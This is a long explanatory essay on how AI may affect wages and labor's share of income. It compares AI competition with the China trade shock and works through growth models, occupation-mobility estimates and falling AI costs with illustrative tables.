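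France has a similar pattern. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022, but a comparison with other firms suggests that intensive AI use has had little effect on firms' total employment. Interest rates rose in France too, so this doesn't settle what caused the fall in hiring.

In the newest American figures, released on 4 December 2026, employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, because people left the labor force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by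 3.7 percent.

Real wages therefore fell by about 0.7 percent. A labor supply shock could have caused that, but so could a burst of inflation unrelated to AI. The missing intercept is as much of a problem here as it was for China, because nobody knows how wages would have changed without AI.

### How changing occupation spreads the effect on wages

If AI reduces demand for bookkeepers, some of them will look for other work. This supports the pay of those who stay, because fewer people compete for bookkeeping jobs, but it lowers pay in the occupations the others enter. The more easily people change occupations, the smaller the difference in pay between exposed and unexposed jobs.

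Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, a paper from the Berlin research institute RFBerlin, put this into a model. In its simplest version, the change in one occupation's wage relative to another's (in logarithms) is:

relative wage change = (σ − ψ)/(κ + σ − 1) × relative change in the cost of the work

σ measures how easily machines replace workers within an occupation, and ψ measures how strongly customers respond when the occupation's work gets cheaper. If σ is larger than ψ, machines replace workers faster than new orders create work for them, so relative pay falls. κ measures how readily people change occupation. At its lowest value, 1, they cannot change at all.

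Suppose AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 10 percent relative to plumbing, σ is 2, and ψ is 1.34, the value Carpena and Galle use.

| How readily people change occupation (κ) | Bookkeepers' pay relative to plumbers' |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | −3.4% |
| 3 | −1.7% |
| 20 | −0.3% |

In the last row, bookkeepers have lost little relative to plumbers because former bookkeepers now compete with plumbers for work. The plumbers share a loss that would otherwise have fallen on bookkeepers alone. The small pay gap in the payroll data could likewise hide a larger loss shared across occupations.

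Real workers can't move equally easily to every occupation. Carpena and Galle divided occupations into routine and non-routine, and used past American data to estimate how readily people move within each set and between the two. Young workers are the most mobile. The estimate for moves between the two sets is 5.4 for young workers and 1.4 for older workers. If AI starts to reduce demand for experienced workers, the damage to their pay could be much greater than anything in the data on 22- to 25-year-olds.

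In the full model, AI raises real wages in all nine broad occupations, from 3.5 percent for scientific technicians to 4.8 percent for mechanics and transportation workers. Employment changes more than relative pay. The technicians' share of jobs falls by 2.5 percent, while the mechanics' and transportation workers' share rises by almost 1.5 percent. People without a high school diploma gain slightly more than people with postgraduate degrees. This is nearly the reverse of the China shock, in which the least educated lost the most.

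The model is useful for showing how workers share gains and losses, but the size of the gains depends on how large a shock AI is. Carpena and Galle based the size of that shock on an experiment in which consultants with access to GPT-4 finished tasks about 25 percent faster, then scaled it up or down for other occupations. They also had to assume a range for how easily AI replaces people, because nobody had estimated it. In the experiment, GPT-4 made consultants faster but did not replace them. If AI can do a consultant's whole job for less than she costs, and can do the same in most of the occupations she might move to, changing jobs will protect her pay much less than it does in this model.

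## What do growth models predict for wages when AI can replace workers?

Most growth models predict that labor's share of income will fall toward zero if AI can do all human work and investors keep building more of it. Wages are harder to predict. If AI replaces people perfectly, wages will depend on what it costs to have AI do the same work, and could fall well below today's. If the economy still needs people for some tasks, wages could instead grow faster than ever, as long as investment keeps up with automation. Scarce land or energy would worsen the outlook for wages.

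### As many AI workers as people

A simple way to model AI is to add it to the workforce. Call the computing equipment and software needed to do one person's work an AI worker. With H human workers and A AI workers, the Cobb-Douglas function becomes:

Y = K^(1/3) × (H + A)^(2/3)

Here K is all other capital, such as buildings and vehicles. Because the equation adds H and A, employers don't care which they use and pay the same for both. An AI worker's wages go to its owner.

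Suppose an economy has an income of 100 and suddenly gets as many AI workers as it has people.

| | Total income | Human workers | Owners of AI workers | Owners of other capital | Humans' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI workers | 100 | 67 | 0 | 33 | 67% |
| One AI worker per person | 159 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 33% |
| One AI worker per person, and twice the other capital | 200 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 33% |

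If other capital stays the same, each worker has half as much of it, and wages fall by 21 percent. Freeman's figures imply a smaller fall, 15 percent, because the workers who joined world markets after 1990 brought some buildings and vehicles with them, and AI workers bring none.

Humans' share of income halves. Under the same equation, labor's share did not change when the global workforce doubled, because the new workers kept their own pay.

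If other capital then doubles too, wages return to their old level, but humans' share stays at one third. The economy produces twice as much as it did before AI, and the whole increase goes to owners.

### Saving now creates more workers

In the Solow model of the post-1990 episode, saving slowly brings wages back because it adds capital for workers to use but can't add workers. With AI, an investor can choose between constructing another building and buying another AI worker.

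Suppose each person produces $100,000 a year using $300,000 of capital such as buildings. Workers earn two thirds of the output, or $66,700, and capital earns 11 percent a year before wear and tear. An AI worker also brings in $66,700 a year, so one that costs less than $600,000 to build earns its owner more than 11 percent. Investors will favor AI workers over buildings. Buildings become scarce relative to workers, which lowers the wage and raises the return on buildings until both investments earn the same return.

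Dividing the wage formula by the return formula gives w/r = 2K/(H + A). When both investments earn the same return, w/r equals the cost of an AI worker, so other capital per worker, K/(H + A), settles at half that cost.

| Cost of an AI worker | Other capital per worker, human or AI | Wage | Yearly return on capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $600,000 | $300,000 | $66,700 | 11% |
| $300,000 | $150,000 | $52,900 | 18% |
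| $75,000 | $37,500 | $33,300 | 44% |

Extra saving doesn't raise wages in this model, because it goes into AI workers as well as buildings. If an AI worker costs $300,000 and wages recover to $66,700, building more AI workers becomes profitable again, and wages fall back to $52,900. Humans' share of income is two thirds of their share of all workers, human and AI, so it keeps falling as the number of AI workers grows. With nine AI workers per person it is under 7 percent, and with 99 it is under 1 percent.

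These figures are for AI workers that wear out as slowly as other capital, at 5 percent a year. If they last only four years, each has to cost less than about $214,000 to be worth building.

The number of AI workers could also grow quickly. The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025) estimates that the world's Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, the number of AI researchers it could run would reach 1.5 billion in six years, whereas it took some 15 years for that many people to join world markets. The estimate is very rough, because nobody knows how much computing the brain does.

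Poor countries might lose the most. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect AI to end the catch-up growth that made countries like China richer, since plentiful labor gives a country little advantage once machines can do the work. Countries' relative incomes would then depend mostly on how much capital they had at the start.

### When does growth explode?

In ordinary growth models, each additional machine eventually adds little output because there are too few people to use it. That limit disappears if machines can replace people. Suppose an AI worker costs $75,000, people save 24 percent of their income and 5 percent of equipment wears out each year. With a return of 44 percent, saving adds almost 11 percent a year to the capital stock before wear, so the economy eventually grows by nearly 6 percent a year without new technology.

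If technology also improves, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which economists call explosive growth. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. This happens even if capital is an imperfect substitute for labor, as long as the elasticity of substitution between them stays above 1, because output can then grow without limit even though the number of people doesn't.

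This can happen even if AI doesn't get cheaper. In the example above, an AI worker that costs $1.2 million isn't worth building. But if capital per worker and wages grow by 2 percent a year while the cost stays the same, it will be worth building in about 35 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rising wages will eventually make full automation profitable, provided it is possible at some price.

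Automating research but not production is less certain to cause explosive growth. New ideas get harder to find and, on the survey's main estimate for the whole economy, the difficulty rises too fast for automated research alone to sustain such growth. Progress in semiconductors and AI software seems to respond much more strongly to research.

Wages don't necessarily rise during the boom. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the H + A model, growth in general productivity raises wages, while cheaper AI workers lower them. With capital's exponent at one third, wages fall if the cost of an AI worker drops more than three times as fast as productivity rises. If productivity grows by 1 percent a year, for example, a 4 percent annual drop in the cost of AI workers would reduce wages.

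### What if AI is a slightly imperfect substitute?

The H + A model treats people and AI workers as interchangeable. A more general version replaces H + A with (H^p + A^p)^(1/p), where p is 1 − 1/e and e is the elasticity of substitution between people and AI. A lower elasticity means the two are less interchangeable, so a mix of them is worth more than the same number of either alone. The table again assumes that one AI worker is added per person and other capital stays fixed.

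| Elasticity between people and AI | Change in wages | Humans' share of income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | +26% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 10 | −16% | 33% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | −21% | 33% |

Humans' share halves in every row, but wages may rise by a quarter or fall by a fifth.

Yango derives the dividing line in a model that treats AI as a separate kind of capital. The line is 1 divided by other capital's exponent, which gives 3 here. More AI raises wages if the elasticity is below 3 and lowers labor's share if it is above 1, so both happen between 1 and 3. Yango considers elasticities above the dividing line implausible, but the estimates behind that judgment come from machines that did parts of jobs, so they are weak evidence about AI that could do whole jobs.

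If other capital grows along with AI, wages rise unless AI is a perfect substitute for workers. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as the locals leave wages unchanged once capital has grown in proportion, while those with different skills raise the locals' total pay, though some locals earn less.

### When some tasks still need people

More detailed models divide work into tasks, some of which only people can do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) assumes that output requires every task, so doing more of one can't easily make up for a lack of another. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. Firms can use machines or people for automated tasks but need people for the rest.

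The wages below come from their equation, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. The wage with no automation is 1, and one machine does as much as one person at any task it can do.

| Tasks that machines can do | Wage with 10 machines per person | Wage with 100 machines per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |

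Automation raises wages at first because output is larger and people can concentrate on the tasks machines can't do. But it also crowds people into fewer tasks. With ten machines per person, wages peak when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks, then fall quickly. With 100 machines per person, people are still very scarce when machines can do 90 percent of tasks. Wages fall to what a machine earns once there are too few human-only tasks to keep everyone busy, which happens at 91 percent with ten machines per person and at 99 percent with 100.

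Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation. They simulated four versions of it:

- If firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow at about 2 percent a year.
- If AI can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If it can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three.
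- If AI quickly automates many tasks but some hard ones remain, wages collapse and then start growing again around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated.

With the values they used, wages grow fastest when firms automate 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate capital can't keep up, and above 18 percent wages eventually collapse. In between, wages keep growing, but more slowly than output. (Korinek and Suh write that labor's share then converges to one, but their formulas imply that it converges to zero.)

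These thresholds aren't forecasts, because they assume that capital earns 50 percent a year under full automation. The size of the collapse is also uncertain. With Korinek and Suh's values, the wage ends up about 64 percent below where it started, but Trammell and Korinek note that other versions of the model fit past data equally well and give a different final wage. We can't tell from past data how much a person will produce relative to a machine once machines do everything. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds a similar rise and fall in a different model. When tasks complement each other and capital doesn't grow, wages rise at first, but the gain eventually disappears as people move into a shrinking set of tasks.

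Labor's share also depends on the price of AI. In the earlier example, a product required ten $10 tasks, people did seven of them, and labor's share was 70 percent. Suppose AI takes over all but two. If AI costs $9 a task, the product costs $92 and workers receive 22 percent of that. If AI costs 10 cents a task, the product costs $20.80 and workers receive 96 percent.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) concludes that workers would be better off if AI were far better than they are at the work it takes over. Farm machinery replaced most 18th-century jobs, and computers now do an enormous amount of work. Yet business spending on computer equipment and software peaks at about 4 percent of GDP, and most of the money goes to work that machines still do badly.

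The history is encouraging, but displaced workers have to find work on the tasks that remain. In the example above, sales must rise three and a half times to keep everyone employed, which is much easier to imagine if the price drops by 79 percent than by 8 percent. The argument also fails if no human tasks are left, as AI Frontiers acknowledges.

People may keep some tasks because of rules about responsibility, however capable AI becomes. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) separates doing work from judging whether it is good enough, and assumes that some judging always needs a person because institutions can't fully delegate certification and liability. In one example, a 10 percent fall in the human labor needed to do the work reduces total labor by 7.5 percent in one occupation but only 5.7 percent in another, where judging takes more of the time. The need for human judging would protect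 some jobs, but a minimum amount for each product doesn't guarantee enough work to employ everyone.

### Can average wages fall below their pre-AI level?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, thinks they can't, at least under his main assumptions. He assumes that AI can eventually do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Energy production might be an example. Other work, such as live performance, can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows.

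In the long run, AI does at least some of every type of bottleneck work. A person who competes with it earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If the computing power needed to do a nurse's job could otherwise produce $40,000 of goods a year, the nurse earns $40,000, even if the economy becomes a thousand times larger. Some of the other work might still be done only by people, but it can't pay more than it would cost to automate. Labor's share of income therefore approaches zero as computing power grows.

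Restrepo argues that average wages don't fall. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they did before, they would produce as much as they used to earn. If the AI economy paid them less than that, total output would rise when they left, which can't happen in a competitive market that already uses everyone efficiently. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before AI, although particular groups of workers can still lose.

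The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. In the H + A model, workers in the zone would also need buildings and vehicles. When the number of workers doubles, the return on those assets rises by 59 percent, so the workers can't simply go back to their old way of life. The total of wages and income from other capital rises from 100 to 106 in the first example, but someone who owns no capital still loses 21 percent. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument about wages fails if other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to make many of them more plentiful.

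Korinek and Suh's wage collapse is consistent with Restrepo's model because the two models start with different amounts of automation. Restrepo's workers begin with no computing power, while Korinek and Suh's model begins with machines already doing 61 percent of tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse to the level they would have with no automation, which isn't below Restrepo's minimum. Today's workers already benefit from a great deal of automation, so their wages could fall a long way before reaching that minimum.

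The path of wages also depends on whether computing power or software is scarcer. If software can do a job long before there are enough chips to run it widely, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually and total wages to keep rising. If chips are plentiful when new software makes it possible to automate a task, wages can drop suddenly. The drop is worst when the task was the last one that only a particular group of workers could do.

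### When AI replaces only some workers

Most of these models treat workers as largely alike. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide them into three groups. AI perfectly replaces the first group, which includes customer service agents and routine coders. The second, which includes doctors and teachers, works with AI but doesn't build it. The third, which includes machine learning engineers, can either build AI or work elsewhere.

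As AI improves, the wages of workers it can replace fall, because employers won't pay them more than AI costs. Doctors' and teachers' wages grow as fast as GDP, and AI builders' wages grow faster. The ratio between the builders' wages and the replaceable workers' wages depends only on how productive AI is, so it stays the same even if many replaceable workers retire. If a single company controls AI, it charges more and sells less, which slows both the growth of total output and the fall in replaceable workers' wages.

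The optimistic part of the result depends on AI never learning to do the doctors' and engineers' work. The model is probably a better guide to a period of uneven automation than to what follows it. In that period, average wages could rise while millions of people take a pay cut.

### Land and energy

Investment can produce more chips, robots and power plants, but not more land. Suppose land receives 5 percent of income in the H + A model, and both other capital and the total number of workers, human and AI, grow a thousandfold. Each worker then has a thousandth as much land to work with, and wages fall by 29 percent. If land receives 10 percent of income, they fall by half.

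Trammell and Korinek's survey shows how much the models' wage predictions depend on land and on whether AI is a perfect substitute for workers. The models assume that machines keep improving.

| Assumptions | Growth | Labor's share | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good but imperfect substitutes | Explosive | Tends to zero | Rise explosively |
| Perfect substitutes | Explosive | Tends to zero | Stagnate |
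| Imperfect substitutes, fixed land | Faster than today | Tends to zero | Could rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes, fixed land | Faster than today | Tends to zero | Tend to zero |

If land is fixed and capital and labor are imperfect substitutes, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 20 when land receives 5 percent of income, or below 10 when it receives 10 percent. Wages can therefore rise over a wide range of elasticities, but not if AI is close to a perfect substitute for labor.

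Korinek and Suh get a gloomier result for wages when they include a fixed supply of minerals that earns 10 percent of income. Even when firms automate only 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages peak after about ten years, because scarce minerals reduce the return on new machines and investment can't keep up with automation. But investment eventually stops, so labor's share of income settles above zero.

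Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will be a hard limit soon. Less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. But wages can fall well before the economy reaches that limit if employers and AI owners bid up the price of land and power.

### Does labor's share have to reach zero?

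Trammell and Patel's essay set off much of the recent argument about wages under AI. They write that accumulating capital used to raise wages because extra hammers are of little use without more hands. If robots can provide the hands, they argue, more capital no longer raises wages, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

They don't think machines can yet replace people well enough to sustain growth alone. If machines could, each technological advance would have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady.

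Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a falling labor share is much easier to explain than one that falls all the way to zero. He argues that the share can reach zero only if machines replace people perfectly or capital grows without limit. Capital will stop growing if its return after depreciation ever falls below what savers demand, which is more likely because AI equipment quickly becomes obsolete. Labor's share might then settle at, say, 30 percent.

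The H + A model supports his point about savings and suggests that he concedes too much on perfect substitution. Suppose an AI worker costs $300,000, people save 24 percent of their income, 5 percent of equipment wears out each year and nothing else changes. The number of AI workers stops growing at 3.3 per person, because all saving then goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Humans' share settles at about 15 percent, even though AI is a perfect substitute for them.

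But this limit disappears after about 17 years if productivity grows by 1 percent a year and the cost of an AI worker stays the same, because the economy can then sustain unlimited growth in AI workers. Albrecht's middle ground therefore seems more likely to be a temporary stage than an end point, unless land or something else that investment can't produce becomes scarce enough to stop the growth.

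Trammell makes the best case against his own prediction in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Some goods, such as concerts, are valuable partly because a person provides them. In his example, people get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and 1 from human-made ones. They spend 9 percent of their income on human-made goods when they have equal amounts of both, 52 percent when they have five times as many machine-made goods, and 99 percent when they have ten times as many. The share rises because once people have nearly all the machine-made goods they want, another car is worth less to them than a concert ticket.

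He still expects labor's share to fall, mainly because companies and AI systems will keep inventing new things to buy. Someone in Mongolia a thousand years ago, not foreseeing cars and smartphones, might have reasoned that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Using human services also takes time that customers could spend on something better. A rich person who prefers driverless taxis wouldn't take one with a driver even if it were free.

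Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks performers are the wrong example. In a 2026 conversation with Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a future in which AI does most of a doctor's work but patients still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and support them. In one of his experiments, people bid more for a one-off art print by a person than for one by AI. When there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print were much lower, while bids for the AI-made one stayed about the same, which suggests people were paying for a connection with the artist.

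Imas and Trammell agree that machines may one day produce most goods without human labor. They disagree about what people will want to buy then, and Imas said that economists have almost no data on it. To estimate labor's future share, economists would need to know how much more people will pay to have a human involved in each service, and how that changes as everything else gets cheaper.

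## How does an AI worker differ from a foreign worker as a competitor?

An AI worker is a harsher competitor than a foreign worker in most ways. It gets cheaper over time, whereas Chinese workers got more expensive. Companies can keep adding AI workers as long as they have chips and power, and an AI worker's earnings go to its owner. AI is a milder competitor in two ways. It still does physical work badly, and it helps most of the firms that use it, whereas imports drove many American firms out of business. Comparative advantage guarantees people some work but not a living wage, though it is commonly used to argue that they will keep well-paid jobs.

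### Chinese workers got more expensive, but AI is getting cheaper

Competition from China eased over time because employers bid up Chinese pay. Hourly pay in Chinese factories tripled between 2005 and 2016, so an American who earned $18 an hour throughout went from costing 15 times as much as a Chinese worker to 5 times as much. The cost of the goods rose more slowly because Chinese workers also produced more per hour. If their productivity kept growing by 8 percent a year, the labor in each Chinese sofa cost only about 30 percent more in 2016 than in 2005.

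The cost of AI, by contrast, is falling, and the change is much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research institute Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, AI could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question. The price of a new ability falls about 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

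These are the costs of answering test questions. A company that uses AI also pays for failed attempts and for someone to check the results, and those costs probably fall much more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that the cost of running the best models available at any given time has stayed flat or risen, though newer models do more for the money.

Still, anyone who does the same work as AI is in a worse position than a factory worker who competed with China. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an engineer might charge $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that OpenAI's GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10. If AI costs $10 today and the price falls 13-fold in a year, the same work will cost 77 cents next year, so halving her rate won't save the engineer's job. Everyone else benefits from the falling price, because once AI has taken over a task,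 further price cuts help customers without eliminating more jobs in that task.

### How many AI workers could there be?

Chinese pay could rise because the number of Chinese workers was limited. Once the 1.5 billion workers had joined world markets, no group of similar size remained outside. Raising and training a new worker takes about twenty years, while a company with spare computing equipment can start another copy of an AI system in minutes.

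Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents, systems that work through tasks on their own, could run on the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many of these chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so together they would supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, the same chips could supply the hours of 8 billion people, more than twice the world's workforce.

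An hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a person's. Agents often work faster, but when Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*). AI companies also need much of their equipment for research. If only a fifth of it serves paying customers, as Li and Bye assume in one calculation, the most capable models would work as many hours as 28 to 140 million people, at most a tenth of the number who joined world markets after 1990.

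But the number might not stay that low for long. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If capacity kept growing at 4.6-fold a year, even the lower figure of 28 million would pass 1.5 billion within three years.

A lack of customers for AI work wouldn't help workers much. Li and Bye calculate that selling all that work at today's prices would require $2.6 to $5.3 trillion of annual revenue, while the leading AI companies would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 at their recent growth rate. If demand falls short, AI companies will have idle chips and a strong reason to cut prices further.

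### Where a lost salary goes

A worker in Shenzhen spends her pay on food, rent and shoes, which creates work for other people, whereas an AI system buys nothing. To see how much this matters, suppose an American furniture company stops paying a machinist $50,000 a year and has the work done in China for $20,000, while an insurance company replaces a claims clerk on the same salary with AI that costs $5,000. These numbers are invented, but the insurance case is in line with the debugging example.

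| Who receives the $50,000 | Work moves to China | AI does the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The people who now do the work | $12,000 | $0 |
| The Chinese factory or AI company, and its suppliers | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| The American company's customers and owners | $30,000 | $45,000 |

Very little of the AI company's $5,000 becomes wages. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Anthropic's revenue is about $14 million per employee, so even if each employee cost $1 million a year, their pay would be about 7 percent of revenue. People also earn wages making the chips and constructing the buildings, but those wages are still small compared with the cost of a salary in most industries.

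In the conversation *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), with Imas and Trammell, one speaker describes the result as a leak. People pay each other for services and also buy things that machines make, but the machines never buy a coffee from a human barista. The machines' owners, however, receive the money and can spend it at the coffee shop. It leaks out of the human economy when they buy more machines, or things that only machines make.

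For American workers, this difference between AI and China is smaller than it looks. In 2007, China bought only about 17 cents of American exports for each dollar Americans spent on Chinese imports, so most of the $12,000 would have created jobs in China or in the countries that sold to it. In Mounk's *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, Autor credits China's growth with spreading prosperity to Central and South America and sub-Saharan Africa as well.

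The largest amount in the table is the $45,000 in the last row. If the insurer passes it on to customers, who spend it on restaurant meals and home repairs, AI creates more work for Americans than the move to China did, but it creates far less if the insurer's owners keep the money and invest it in chips.

Poor countries have more reason to worry. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Most data centers earn their income in the world's richest country, whereas a Chinese factory paid wages in one of the poorer ones. Americans who own no shares could at least vote to tax that income, but a garment worker in Bangladesh can't.

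### Office work and physical work

Chinese imports were almost entirely goods, as Adam Ozimek notes in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI Shock vs the China Shock* (2026). Container ships can't carry services such as haircuts or tax preparation, so a laid-off furniture worker who found a job in a hospital or a shop no longer competed with China.

AI can do work that was never sent abroad, such as scheduling appointments or checking local insurance claims. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. That estimate must use a very broad definition, because the whole workforce is only about 160 million. But even 50 million would be about eight times the roughly 6 million workers in the industries most exposed to imports.

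Physical work is much harder to automate than office work. Robots have difficulty walking across a cluttered kitchen, even though computers can easily multiply ten-digit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by the end of the decade, the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. For now, then, office workers face harsher competition from AI than they did from China, while people who repair, cook, build or clean face milder competition.

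But those jobs may not pay well if many more people want them. Gardels's *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'* describes a poor outlook for care-home orderlies, janitors, security guards and food service workers, because AI does little to make them more productive and many people can do their work. Autor is more hopeful about occupations such as nursing, where AI could raise the value of people's work by giving them knowledge that only doctors used to have.

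### Autor's three contrasts

Autor told Gardels that the shocks from AI and China are both big changes that can happen quickly, but he rejects the rest of the comparison for three reasons.

One difference is geography. Autor suggests that AI's effects will be spread much more widely than those of Chinese imports, which is consistent with the exposure scores. He says the United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs, but nobody talks about a "clerical shock" because there is "no clerical capital of America". Scattered losses are easier on towns, which are less likely to lose their main employer, but may be harder on the workers, who get less attention and less help.

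Another difference is that imports eliminated entire industries at once, while AI changes the tasks within jobs. When the last sofa factory in a region closed, its upholsterers had no local employer left who wanted their skills. When AI takes over a clerk's work, her industry still exists and may need her for something else. Rogelberg gives the example of radiology, where AI has automated parts of the imaging process but the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in a decade.

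This is an advantage as long as AI does only part of each job. Autor may be too confident that AI won't put industries out of business. A translation agency, for example, could lose its customers if they can get good translations directly from an AI system.

Finally, Autor said on a podcast in July 2025 that American firms had experienced Chinese competition as "a pure negative competitive shock" but that many would experience AI as an increase in productivity. Suppose a North Carolina company makes a sofa for $450 and sells it for $500. If an equally good Chinese sofa sells for $350, the company can't match the price without losing $100 on each sale, so its owners and workers both lose. If instead AI saves the company $50 a sofa on design, sales and bookkeeping, its profit on each sofa doubles, but its bookkeeper loses her job.

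AI Frontiers reports that in February 2026 Jack Dorsey announced Block would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because it needed fewer workers with AI tools.

The contrast between imports and AI is a little weaker than Autor suggests, because cheap Chinese parts also helped many manufacturers. Rogelberg links those parts to a 50 percent rise in American manufacturing's real value added between 2001 and 2024. AI can also hurt firms whose competitors use it better.

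This difference makes AI competition less harmful to the economy overall, because a profitable company pays taxes, keeps some of its staff and may expand. But it could leave the people who lose their jobs with fewer political allies. The owners of a furniture company had a reason to join their workers in asking Congress for protection from Chinese imports, while the owners of Block have no such reason to oppose AI.

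Owners of capital are likely to gain even when workers lose, so Autor likes the idea of giving everyone some capital, for example through an investment account that the government opens for each child. Most people's only asset is their ability to work, he told Gardels, so they have nothing to fall back on if that ability loses its value. He thinks giving people capital would be more politically durable than a universal basic income, which requires taxpayers to keep paying for other people.

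### How fast could it happen?

Autor told Mounk that the speed of a change matters as well as its size. He thinks labor-intensive American factories would have declined anyway over a couple of decades. Instead, manufacturing lost about 4 million jobs in seven years, partly because of China, and the labor market couldn't adjust that quickly.

Speed matters because retirements can absorb more of the job losses when they are spread over more years. Suppose people in an occupation work for 40 years and are evenly spread by age, and half of their jobs have to go. Over 20 years, half of them retire, so employers can stop hiring and lay nobody off. Over five years, only an eighth retire, and employers have to lay off another three eighths of the original workforce.

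American imports from China grew nearly 13-fold between 1991 and 2007. Li and Bye report that the leading AI companies' revenue has recently grown fivefold a year, a rate at which it would grow 13-fold in about 19 months. This pace is less impressive than it sounds because AI companies started from almost nothing, and they can't keep it up for long. But their customers already have computers and internet connections, while China had to build factories and ports to export goods.

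AI will be slowed by scarce chips and by the time it takes to build data centers and connect them to the grid. Franz cites a projection that data centers' electricity use will more than double by 2030, to roughly what Japan uses today. He also puts AI investment at perhaps 2 percent of world GDP, whereas Chinese investment peaked at about half of China's GDP. Investors could therefore still put in much more if AI stays profitable. Despite the shortages, the computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. AI will probably affect wages sooner after its arrival than Chinese trade did, although companies also need time to reorganize their work.

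### Have abler competitors made ordinary work worthless before?

Tabarrok offers a historical reason for optimism. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities, better transport and modern communications have put the average worker in competition with tens or hundreds of millions more people, many of them better at every task. Ordinary workers' incomes still rose a great deal, which he takes as evidence that more capable competitors don't make ordinary work worthless.

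Tabarrok attributed this to comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others would to do it. A brilliant physicist might be the best worker on an assembly line, but an hour there is an hour she can't spend teaching, so the factory hires somebody else. He expects the same of AI, since AI systems will never be unlimited or free.

Suppose that in an hour AI can write 20 reports or make 4 phone calls, while a person can write 1 report or make 2 calls. AI is faster at both, but it gives up 5 reports for each call, while the person gives up only half a report, so it makes sense for the person to make the calls. But the pay for this job depends on how scarce AI is.

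| | AI is scarce | AI is abundant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of an hour of AI's time | $200 | $2 |
| Price of a report | $10 | $0.10 |
| Cost of having AI make a call | $50 | $0.50 |
| Most a person can earn from an hour of calls | $100 | $1 |

The person has the same comparative advantage in both columns, but the hourly wage drops from as much as $100 to at most $1. That dollar buys ten reports, as $100 did before. But people also need food and housing, which require land, and AI may not make land cheaper.

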